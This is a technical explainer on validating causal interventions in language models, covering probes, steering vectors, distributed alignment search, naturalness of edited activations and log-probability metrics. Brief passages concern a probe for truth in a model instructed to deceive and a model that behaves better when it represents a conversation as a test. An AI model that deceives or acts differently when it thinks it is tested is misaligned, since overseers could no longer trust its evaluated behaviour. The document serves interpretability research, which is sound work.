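Because reliability is a harmonic mean, an edit that does nothing scores close to zero: its selectivity is perfect, but its completeness is close to zero. However, reliability alone doesn't show which of the two scores was low, and this affects how to interpret the result. Low completeness is an obvious explanation if the verb doesn't change, while low selectivity means that something other than grammatical number may have caused any change. It seems better to set separate pass marks for completeness and selectivity, and to use reliability for comparing methods.

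### Six ways of editing BERT

Canby and colleagues compared six methods. Two try to remove number: INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction it uses, and RLACE searches for a small subspace to delete. AlterRep takes INLP's classifiers and pushes the activation to the other side of each one's boundary, much as Hao and Linzen did by reversing coordinates. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack come from research on fooling image classifiers. They follow the gradient of a small nonlinear probe to find a limited change that reverses its answer. These are the last-layer results, with each method at its most reliable strength:

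| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | reverse | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | reverse | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | reverse | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits generally had higher completeness but lower selectivity. No method did well at every layer. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

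INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, but INLP, which removes a property, scores 0.33 for completeness, while AlterRep, which reverses it, scores 1.00. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is removal itself. Swapping *boy* for *boys* gives a sentence whose activations show what a successful reversal should look like, but no English sentence has a subject without number. The probes were therefore never trained on anything like a "numberless" activation, and may read one poorly. If so, a removal method's low completeness score could be due to the probe as much as the edit.

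Edits that scored higher on reliability tended to cause larger drops in BERT's accuracy at choosing verbs, which was 98.6% before any edit. Canby and colleagues take this as a sign that their framework is useful. The inference is reasonable for grammatical number, because other experiments already indicate that BERT uses it. For a property whose use is in doubt, trusting a probe because its readings correlate with behaviour would be circular.

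The behavioural results would also have been a poor guide to the quality of the edits. At high strengths, the gradient methods could disrupt verb agreement as much as AlterRep did, but by then they were past their most reliable setting and their selectivity had fallen much further.

### The same scores on Llama and Pythia

All of this is 2024 work on a model from 2018 with 12 layers. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores and the same source of sentences to two models that write text from left to right. They also introduced an edit of their own, called HDMI. Their last-layer results include:

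| Method | Model | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| FGSM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| HDMI | Pythia-70M | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | Pythia-70M | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | Pythia-70M | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable with those for BERT, partly because Khorasani and colleagues treat "no nearby noun" as a third value of the untargeted property. Still, AlterRep's selectivity of 0.32 on Pythia shows that a good score on one model does not carry over to another, so researchers have to repeat the check on the model they are studying.

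HDMI has the best reliability in the table on both models, but its method shows a weakness in the check. Instead of using a probe, it repeatedly adds to the representation the gradient of the logit difference between the wanted verb and the original one. At the last layer, that gradient is w_are − w_is, the difference between the two rows of the final matrix that produce those logits. Each step of size α therefore raises the logit difference by α‖w_are − w_is‖². With enough steps, the verb will change whatever role the subject's number plays in the model.

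Yet this edit has a completeness of 0.94 on Llama according to the validation probe for subject number. This is probably because, just before the model writes the verb, "the subject is plural" and "the next word is *are*" are almost the same information, and a probe trained on correct sentences cannot distinguish them. A variant that raised the logit of the wanted verb without lowering that of the other verb reached only 0.74, which fits this explanation. Khorasani and colleagues describe HDMI as a way to change the properties a hidden state encodes, and they score it with validation probes alone. Passing the probe at this location would be little evidence that the model *uses* subject number, because an edit aimed directly at the output also passes.

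The same doubt applies to the last-layer figures for BERT. It applies less to a check at an earlier layer or at a position before the verb, or to a probe trained on sentences that include many agreement errors.

### Which properties should stay the same

Selectivity covers only the properties that someone measured, which in these studies was a single property. Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a benchmark of sentences built from templates, with the type of preposition in the last few words as the untargeted property. On a task about choosing *he* or *she*, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1.00 on both models. Their example sentence, *John walked because*, contains no preposition. If the other sentences in the task have none either, the property never varies, and no amount of damage could lower the score.

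A broader check covers many features without naming them in advance. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures how steering changes a fixed panel of frequently active features later in the model, and relates the spread of those changes to the size of the effect on the logits. This can detect damage that nobody predicted, but researchers can't tell from a count of altered features which of them matter.

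Some side effects of an edit follow from the meaning of the target concept. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how Llama-3.1-8B judges the mood of short stories, found that steering towards sadness also raised the model's ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. It would arguably be stranger if sadness increased and happiness stayed the same. Untargeted properties should therefore be ones that can stay the same when the target changes, as *keys* can stay plural when *boy* becomes *boys*.

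### Readings that change by arithmetic

A researcher who steers along a direction v may want to confirm the edit by measuring the activation's projection on v. If v has length 1,

v · (h + αv) = v · h + α

The projection rises by exactly α even in a model with random weights, so measuring it confirms only that the code ran. The check cannot fail, which makes it the activation-level version of a behavioural gate.

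Using another probe helps less than one might expect. For a linear probe with weights w at the same layer and position,

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If w also has length 1, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, and α is 8, the probe's score rises by 4. We can calculate this increase without running the rest of the model, but it still shows that v points partly towards an independent estimate of the property. However, two probes trained to predict the same labels from similar sentences will tend to find similar directions even when they share no data. A different type of probe, or one trained on a different kind of sentence, provides a harder test.

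In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to read the difficulty of a maths problem from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then identified the last-layer attention heads whose output moved the probe's score most between easy and hard problems. When they strengthened the "easy" heads and weakened the "hard" ones, the same probe's difficulty estimates fell by 26% to 41%. But they had chosen these heads for their effect on that probe, so a large shift was close to guaranteed.

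They then ran a stricter version with separate data for training the probe, choosing the heads and testing. They measured the effect with a second probe that hadn't been used to choose the heads. On Qwen, the edit lowered this probe's estimate by 0.135, while altering randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.370. The estimate from a third probe, of a different type, moved slightly in the wrong direction. The edit did better on a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (−0.653, against −0.073 for random heads) and on Llama (−0.273, against +0.010). The reverse edit, from easy to hard, had almost no effect on Llama.

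On Qwen, the edit that failed this check still made the model's answers 108 tokens shorter on average, and 90 tokens shorter than altering random heads did. A behavioural check would have counted it as a successful change to represented difficulty. In the earlier experiment, an edit meant to make problems seem *harder* had also shortened Qwen's answers, so any disturbance of these heads may affect answer length.

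### Reading at a later layer

An edit can also pass a check at the layer where it is made, then fade in later layers. In *Stories in Space*, steering Llama with a probe's weights at a single early layer changed the readings there, but the effect disappeared after a few layers and the model's ratings of the story did not change. Steering at eight neighbouring layers at once had an effect that lasted to the output. Single-layer steering also had a lasting effect when the vector was instead the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples.

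*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports something similar in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. Steering at layer 6 changed a probe's estimate of how far the refinement had progressed, but by the last layers most estimates were almost back to normal. Only steering towards extreme values left a lasting difference.

Both studies interpret the fading as the model correcting the edit. Later layers may instead have never read that direction, and their own updates may have gradually outweighed it. Either way, a check at the edited layer would have passed an intervention that had little or no effect in later layers, and the unchanged output would have looked like evidence against the causal claim.

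Measuring the representation at a layer after the intervention requires a probe trained at that layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tracked the change caused by a steering vector through the model and compared that change with steering vectors trained for each later layer. The similarity dropped quickly until the two were nearly orthogonal. Projecting a later activation onto the original vector, or onto that layer's own steering vector, could therefore miss a change that was still having an effect.

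Reading from a later layer doesn't completely remove the arithmetic problem, because each layer adds to the activation and αv stays in the sum unless something cancels it. One precaution is to subtract αv from the later activation before applying the probe, so that any remaining change in the reading comes from the model's response. Another is to read from a different position, since a vector added at *man* can affect the activation at *park* only through attention. The reading should still come well before the verb, or it will measure the output.

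### Signals the model ignores and signals the probe misses

Even a well-placed independent probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could recover how deeply nested each bracket was from small models trained to process balanced brackets, but deleting the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

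Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how this can affect a manipulation check. They studied a probe that decodes whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to deceive, labels statements "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked the features once by how closely they align with the probe and once by how strongly the logit difference between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

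Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe shifted the probe's reading by 0.24 in relative terms but changed 6% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly on both lists shifted the reading by only 0.05 but changed 13% of the answers, or up to 27% with a larger set. Removing random features changed 1%. Someone who checked only the probe's reading would judge the first edit far better than the second.

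Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which probably exaggerates the contrast. When they ranked the features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe-only features also had a much larger effect than random ones, so the model doesn't ignore them entirely. Even so, an experimenter who removed only the probe-only features would see a large change in the reading and little change in behaviour, and might wrongly conclude that the model makes no use of truth, when the more influential shared features were still in place.

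The opposite error occurs when a readout misses something the model uses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are steering vectors meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without being shown examples. The readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to activations from earlier layers to show which words already score highest. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models and counted each method as successful above 10% accuracy. Both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations. In ten, steering succeeded but the logit lens failed at every layer, and in three, only the logit lens succeeded.

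The clearest case is the country-capital task on Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy but the correct answer was among the lens's top ten words in at most 5.6% of examples. The 5.6% comes from runs without steering in which the model was given no examples of the task, so part of the gap may be due to the model not attempting it. But when Nadaf applied the lens during steering, the figure rose only to 7.8%. In Mistral, by contrast, steering could raise the lens's accuracy from about 1% to 92% on one task.

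This is good evidence that the logit lens makes a poor validation probe, but a different probe might have detected the change. The lens tests for the answer, *Paris*, whereas the vector presumably carries something closer to an instruction to name the capital, and Nadaf did not train a probe to detect which task the model was performing. The lens is also scored only on the next token, while steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in a five-token continuation. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction, so some of the remaining gap may come from answers that appear a token or two later.

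### What a pass permits

An imperfect probe weakens negative results most, as the example of the 100 interventions shows. With a perfect probe, a changed verb favoured the claim by 15 to 1 and an unchanged verb counted against it by 3.8 to 1. Now suppose that 40 interventions pass but only 24 of them changed the information the model actually uses. If the claim is true, about 19 of the 40 will change behaviour (75% of 24, plus 5% of the other 16). If it is false, 2 will, as before. A changed verb still favours the claim by more than 9 to 1, but an unchanged verb counts against it by only 1.8 to 1, which is close to no evidence.

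If an intervention passes this check, a researcher can treat the model's subsequent behavior as a test of the claim. Passing doesn't show that the model uses the property, because the check doesn't examine outputs, and it doesn't rule out a bypass path operating alongside the intended one. It also doesn't establish that the property is labeled correctly. For example, a probe trained on plurals that all end in *-s* will register a change in number when an edit changes only the ending. Failing the check is evidence against the intervention rather than the claim.

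The threshold for a complete edit should come from the probe's readings on ordinary sentences. If the probe gives real plural subjects an average probability of 0.93, an edit that reaches 0.93 is complete, and one that reaches 1.00 may have pushed the activation outside the model's normal range. The edit should also produce a larger shift than a control of the same size, such as a random direction or randomly chosen heads. On Qwen, a shift that looked like a modest success was smaller than the one from random heads. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) set a higher standard in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They count an edit as changing the model's state only if a later computation uses the new value in the way its meaning implies. A probe reading cannot show this, even if the change looks complete.

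## Checking that the changed activation is natural and that the model uses it

An edit can satisfy the validation probe and change the verb while putting the model in a state that no sentence would produce. The later layers were trained on activations that come from text, so they may respond to this state in a way they never respond to real sentences. The changed verb would then be weak evidence about how the model normally chooses between *is* and *are*. A researcher can measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones and test whether later layers treat the new value as they would a natural one.

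### How far an edit strays

The simplest check is to compare the size of the edit with the size of a natural change. If replacing *man* with *men* in the text moves the activation by a distance of 2, then adding a steering vector of length 16 moves it eight times as far. An edit of the right size can still point in the wrong direction, so it also helps to measure the distance from each edited activation to the nearest natural one. These distances can all be small even when the edit removes the variety found among real plurals, for example by sending every sentence to the same natural plural activation.

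*Earth Mover's Distance* measures how far apart two collections of activations are. For collections of equal size, it is the smallest average distance the points in one must move to match the other. Suppose three natural plural activations sit at 4, 5 and 6 along some axis, and a second natural sample sits at 4, 5 and 7. The distance between the samples is 1/3, because one point in three moves by 1. If the edited activations sit at 9, 10 and 11, their distance from the first sample is 5. Any two samples differ somewhat, so the 5 should be compared with the natural-to-natural baseline of 1/3. The natural sample should contain what the edit was meant to imitate, here plural subjects. If it contained all subjects, an edit that left every noun singular could still look natural.

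*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to three common kinds of edit: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping part of an activation along learned directions. All three left the activations further from natural ones than the baseline.

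They also prove that for one simple kind of patching some departure is unavoidable. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius r around the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes avoids this. In any other, the value of one coordinate limits the values that another can take, and a swap can break the limit. The proof guarantees that some pairs of activations produce an unnatural patch, but not that most pairs do or that the result is misleading.

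Natural activations can also lie along a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages form a loop, with the days in order. The researchers then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve fitted through the averages. They call moving along the curve *manifold steering*.

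Both routes start and end at the same averages. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't adjacent along the straight line. On some tasks, unrelated words also became more probable than every correct kind of answer near the straight line's midpoint. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each route by how far its output distributions differed from those of the untouched model. For weekdays the curve scored 0.34 and the straight line 0.93, and across weekdays, months, letters and ages the curve did 2.8 times better on average.

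They also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. These lay closer to the fitted curve than the straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays). The match is less surprising because the activations came from layer 28 of 32, where little computation remains before the output. But it suggests that steering at an intermediate strength isn't necessarily a gentler version of the full edit, because a point partway between two natural activations may not correspond to anything the model normally represents.

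### When straying matters

Grant and colleagues call a departure *harmless* if it cannot affect the computation that the claim is about. The clearest case is a change δ that the next weight matrix W ignores:

W(h + δ) = Wh

An edit to an activation may alter some intermediate layers without changing the model's output. Such an edit undermines claims about those layers but not claims about the output, so it can be acceptable for one study and not for another.

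A departure is *pernicious* if it produces its effect through a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with four inputs and three hidden units, in which the network answers "A" if any hidden unit is active. The natural activations are

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

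The first A activates hidden unit 1, the second A activates unit 2, and neither B activates any hidden unit. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs "A". But this edit activates unit 3, which adds the first two inputs and subtracts the last two. None of the four natural activations turns that unit on. An experimenter who saw only the output would count the edit as a success, even though it doesn't show how the network recognises a real A.

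As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited activation to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A's. Unit 3 becomes inactive and the network no longer outputs "A". However, that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two A's, so the network does not classify the average as "A" either. Steering vectors are often built from averages of natural activations, and this example shows that such averages need not be natural themselves.

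A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the edited activation still gives "A" in most contexts, but a context signal of 0.8 changes the answer to a third class, C. With natural activations, no signal below 1 produces C. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an edit in several contexts as well as reporting how far it departs from natural activations.

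They also suggest a way to estimate whether a particular departure is harmless. The researcher finds the natural activations closest to the edited one, computes the main directions in which they vary, and takes the part of the edited activation that those directions do not capture. The researcher then adds this part to many natural activations. If the outputs stay the same, the departure is probably harmless, although the test can miss effects that appear only in untested contexts.

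Another option is to train the edit to keep activations close to natural ones. In simulated data, a penalty on the difference reduced the Earth Mover's Distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of edits still had the intended effect. Across 30 training runs, edits that produced less natural activations worked less well on classes they had not been trained on (R² = 0.73). These results come from a small network with known features, so they are only suggestive for language models. On a Llama-based model, a similar penalty reduced the distance without making the edit less effective. A smaller distance lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but doesn't exclude one.

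### Interchange interventions and the subspace illusion

One popular way to test a causal claim begins with a simple algorithm that the model might implement. For verb agreement, the algorithm could be to find the subject's number and then choose the verb. The researcher runs the model on *the man in the park* and on *the boys near the lake*, then replaces the part of the first run's activation that supposedly holds number with the same part from the second run. If the algorithm is right, the model should now continue the first phrase with *are*. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of tested swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

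The researcher still has to find the part that holds number. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) does this by gradient descent, adjusting a direction v until swaps along it produce the predicted outputs. For a single direction of length 1, the swap is

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Because DAS trains the direction on outputs, a high score could come from a bypass path. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain one way this can happen. Suppose v is the sum of two directions, scaled to length 1. Along the first, which they call *disconnected*, the activation differs between the two inputs, but no later part of the model uses that difference. Along the second, which they call *dormant*, the activation hardly varies on natural inputs, but changing it would affect the output. The term in brackets then includes the difference along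 the disconnected direction. Multiplying by the final v also adds that difference along the dormant direction, which changes the output.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Unit 1 is disconnected, unit 2 is dormant, and unit 3 carries the signal. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, so the hidden units hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping unit 3 would also give 5, but here unit 3 still holds 1. The output changed because unit 2 now holds 2, while on real inputs it is always 0.

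Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them, such as *After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed the milk to*. The correct next word is *Mary*. Earlier research had found that the model tracks which name came first and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. DAS still found a direction in that MLP's hidden activations that seemed to carry the order of the names.

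The score for each swap is the average percentage by which it reduced the logit difference between the two names. A score above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | In the layer 8 MLP | In the running sum after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
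| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores. Swapping the whole MLP activation, which inserts only values that occur naturally, made the right answer slightly more likely. The direction in the running sum passed both checks. (For the running sum, "disconnected" means that the three attention heads known to use the name order do not read it.)

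In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations normally vary in ways that don't pass through later weights, so a good direction will usually have a disconnected part too. They apply the test to unit 3 of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of that direction that passes through the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the real direction would look illusory by this test.

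This calculation depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define swaps for vectors of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length moves the output all the way to 5. (Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the apparent illusion, but in this network it removes it.) The part of the illusory direction that the weights read points exactly the same way as this vector, so it also gives 5. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, and the example gives little support to either side. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction take the role of the real one.

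Wu and colleagues have two stronger objections to the experiments. The first is that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. The second is that an experiment on factual recall trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model repeat the answer from the source run.

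The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment, interchange intervention accuracy was 70% in the running sum and 4% in the MLP, compared with 74.8% and 4.2% in the original. They disagree about what the MLP direction is. It could be one of two real signals that normally cancel out, which a swap would reveal by changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility but think it unlikely, partly because they could still find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. That seems a good reason not to conclude that the trained MLP uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the running sum, which every signal at that position passes through, and checking more than the final output.

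### When the alignment is too flexible

DAS looks for linear directions, but the definition of interchange intervention accuracy doesn't require them. A researcher could instead use a neural network to convert activations into the algorithm's variables and back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if this conversion is unrestricted. We could then learn nothing about the model from a perfect score because, roughly speaking, a flexible enough conversion can carry out the algorithm itself.

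Most studies avoid the problem by allowing only linear conversions. Their scores therefore depend on the assumption that models encode information linearly, but the weekday loop suggests that a straight path can poorly reflect what a model represents. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better score.

The weekday experiment suggests a partial solution. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curve to natural activations, grouped by the correct answer, and only then measured what happened to the outputs. The fit was flexible, but they did not tune it to make the intervention succeed. When a study does train its conversion on outputs, it helps to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the random network scores equally well, the score is not evidence about what the trained model learned.

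### An edit that later steps compute from

Even if the edited activations look natural and the swap score is high, later layers may not use the edited value for what it means. Shih and colleagues designed a task that can test this directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state has one of four positions and a hidden bit, 0 or 1. The position depends only on which moves have occurred, while the bit also depends on their order. A fixed rule determines whether each move flips the bit, based on the move and the current position. They used two sets of rules, from the mathematical groups Q8 and D8.

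Suppose the model has just written that the bit is 1. Shih and colleagues left that text alone and changed the activation at that token in layer 12:

z̃ = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the average activation for the current state s, and μ(s̃) is the average for the same position with the opposite bit. Π keeps only the part of the difference in a 16-dimensional subspace estimated from separate examples. This is called a rank-16 edit. If the model uses the edited value, its next bit should be the result of applying the next move to s̃, even though the text still shows s.

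The next bit matched the edited state in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in the directions left over after removing the chosen subspace, produced a match in about 2% of cases. This rate is far below 50% because those edits had almost no effect, so the model still continued correctly from the state in the text.

A vector that favoured one answer might still do well on some of these items. In the *move-swap* test, Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. If the edited bit is 0, a move that keeps it should lead to 0 and a move that flips it should lead to 1, so the same answer can't be right for both. The model gave the answer for the actual move more often than the answer for the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

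The *conflicting-continuation* test checks whether the inserted activation already contains a next answer. Shih and colleagues copied an activation from a real occurrence of the state s̃ where the next move differed from the one in the current prompt and led to the opposite bit. The model followed the move in its current prompt in 80% of cases for Q8 and 90% for D8, and otherwise gave the answer from the run the activation came from.

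These results depended on how the model had been trained. As expected, a probe could read the current bit perfectly in the original Qwen model, in a version trained to give only final answers, and in the version trained to write every state, since the bit is written in the text at that token. But only the version trained to write every state computed from the edited bit, while the other two stayed at chance. The full set of tests also worked on a Mistral model trained the same way, with 93% and 94% agreement.

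When the Qwen model wrote its own list of states, the results were weaker for Q8. Shih and colleagues kept only the runs that were correct up to the edited token. This selection is fair because it comes before the edit. Agreement was 90% for D8 but 66% for Q8, below the 70% pass mark they had set in advance. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of these runs for Q8 and 85% for D8.

They also tested which attention connections carried the edit's effect. In Q8, blocking one connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the next answer, removed 94% of the effect. In D8, removing 69% required blocking four connections. In both cases, the effect travelled largely through connections that carry the current bit to where the model works out the next one, as expected if the edit changed the model's record of the state.

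### Steering at 77 times the natural size

Shih and colleagues then examined function vectors, the task-inducing steering vectors that Nadaf also studied. On the Q8 task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the state edit. But it changed the activation about twice as much, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit. The two edits therefore had similar results but changed the activation in very different ways. This comparison can't rule out that later layers convert one into the other.

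The prompts for ordinary language tasks each contained ten worked examples. Correct prompts paired every word with its right answer (*dog → perro*, *cat → gato*), while shuffled prompts mixed up the answers. A function vector built from correct prompts can make the model perform the task on a shuffled one. If it does so by recreating the model's normal state, copying the activation from the matching correct prompt should also work, and so should a function vector scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations.

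The tests covered past-tense formation in Qwen and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama, with 64 new prompts for each task. The scores below measure how far each edit moved the log-probabilities towards the right answer. A score of 1 is the average effect of copying the correct prompt's final-token activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
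| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the matching correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. It worked at a point where the model's own activation did not, so it cannot have worked by recreating that activation there.

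The models also didn't seem to turn the vector into a lasting representation of the task. Shih and colleagues added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had used it to build a separate representation, the effect should have survived the subtraction. The effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, where unrelated vectors of the same size were also starting to affect the answer.

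This is good evidence against one explanation of how these vectors work, but it leaves others open. The single-layer copy replaced only the final token's activation, so information from the shuffled examples could still reach later layers through earlier tokens. A much larger vector might overcome that interference and still carry information about the task. Shih and colleagues also chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so 77 and 26 are not typical values for steering vectors. An oversized edit should lower confidence that the model normally works this way, but doesn't rule that out.

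### Where the criterion needs a rule nobody has

Shih and colleagues reserve the term *computational state* for a value that passes tests like the move-swap. An edit just before the output shows only that the edit can change the answer, while one at an earlier layer shows that later computation responds to it. To show that the edit changed a state, the experimenter has to vary what happens next and find that the result changes as expected from the edited value.

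Grammatical number allows a simple version of this test. Suppose a researcher edits the activation at *men* to make it singular. After *the men near the woman*, the next verb should change from *are* to *is*. After *the men and the woman*, it should stay *are*, because two singular nouns joined by *and* take a plural verb. A vector that merely favours *is* would wrongly push the verb towards *is* after the second phrase too.

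The full test requires a known update rule, which gives what should follow from each value in each situation. Shih and colleagues had no such rule for translation or past tense, so they fell back on comparisons with natural activations. The difficulty is greater for a claim such as "the model behaves better because it represents the conversation as a test". Nobody can say independently what a model should do once it has that representation, since that is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

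A partial substitute is to test consequences that follow from the representation's meaning but don't depend on the behaviour in question. For example, a model that now represents the conversation as real should give different answers about who will read its reply and whether its actions will affect anyone. The researcher should write these predictions down before the experiment and include some cases where the edit should make no difference, like the sentence with *and*. These predictions are less precise than a rule that fixes the next bit exactly, and a vector that changes how the model generally talks about tests could satisfy several of them at once.

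## Choosing among log-probability metrics

Once an edit has passed the checks on the activations, the researcher can measure its effect on the output. A log-probability metric reduces two lists of many thousands of probabilities, one without the edit and one with it, to a single number. The common metrics can lead to different conclusions about whether the same edit worked.

### Five scores for one edit

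Let z_a be the logit of answer a, and let P and Q be the model's output distributions without and with the edit. The *probability* of an answer is

P(a) = e^{z_a} / Σ e^{z_k}

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives the *log-probability*:

log P(a) = z_a − log Σ e^{z_k}

The *logit difference* compares two named answers, and the sum cancels because both answers share it:

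LD(a, b) = z_a − z_b = log P(a) − log P(b)

*KL divergence* compares the whole distributions. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log (P(k) / Q(k))

*Top-answer accuracy* is the percentage of prompts on which the claim's predicted answer has the highest logit. The interchange intervention accuracy used with distributed alignment search is a version of it.

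Suppose that after *the man in the park* a model assigns 90% probability to *is*, 1% to *are* and 5% to *was*, and spreads the other 4% thinly over many words. A researcher edits the activation at *man* to make it plural. The table lists four possible results and their scores on each metric.

| Result of the edit | *is* / *are* / *was* / rest (%) | Change in LD(*are*, *is*) | Change in log P(*are*) | Change in P(*are*) | KL | Top answer |
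|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full switch to plural | 10 / 81 / 5 / 4 | +6.6 | +4.4 | +80 points | 1.93 | *are* |
| Partial switch | 70 / 21 / 5 / 4 | +3.3 | +3.0 | +20 points | 0.20 | *is* |
| Change of tense | 5 / 1 / 90 / 4 | +2.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.46 | *was* |
| General damage | 9 / 1 / 5 / 85 | +2.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.95 | *is* |

(The KL column treats the remaining words as a single outcome.)

The logit difference registers the partial switch, which top-answer accuracy misses. It also ignores anything that raises *is* and *are* equally, such as an edit that makes the model more likely to write a verb of any kind, so it suits the claim that a representation decides between two specified answers. However, it also rises by 2.9 and 2.3 for two edits that leave *are* at 1%, because they make the wrong answer less likely without making the right one more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about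 this problem in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The run to be edited usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so almost any damage that flattens the output will increase the logit difference. They advise looking at the two answers' log-probabilities separately, which would reveal both false positives here.

Those two edits don't change the log-probability of *are*. This metric suits claims that a representation controls one answer, especially an unlikely one. But it doesn't show which other answers became less likely, and it can increase whether an edit favours plural verbs or all verbs. Probability has the same weakness, but it gives the most direct estimate of how often the model will produce the answer.

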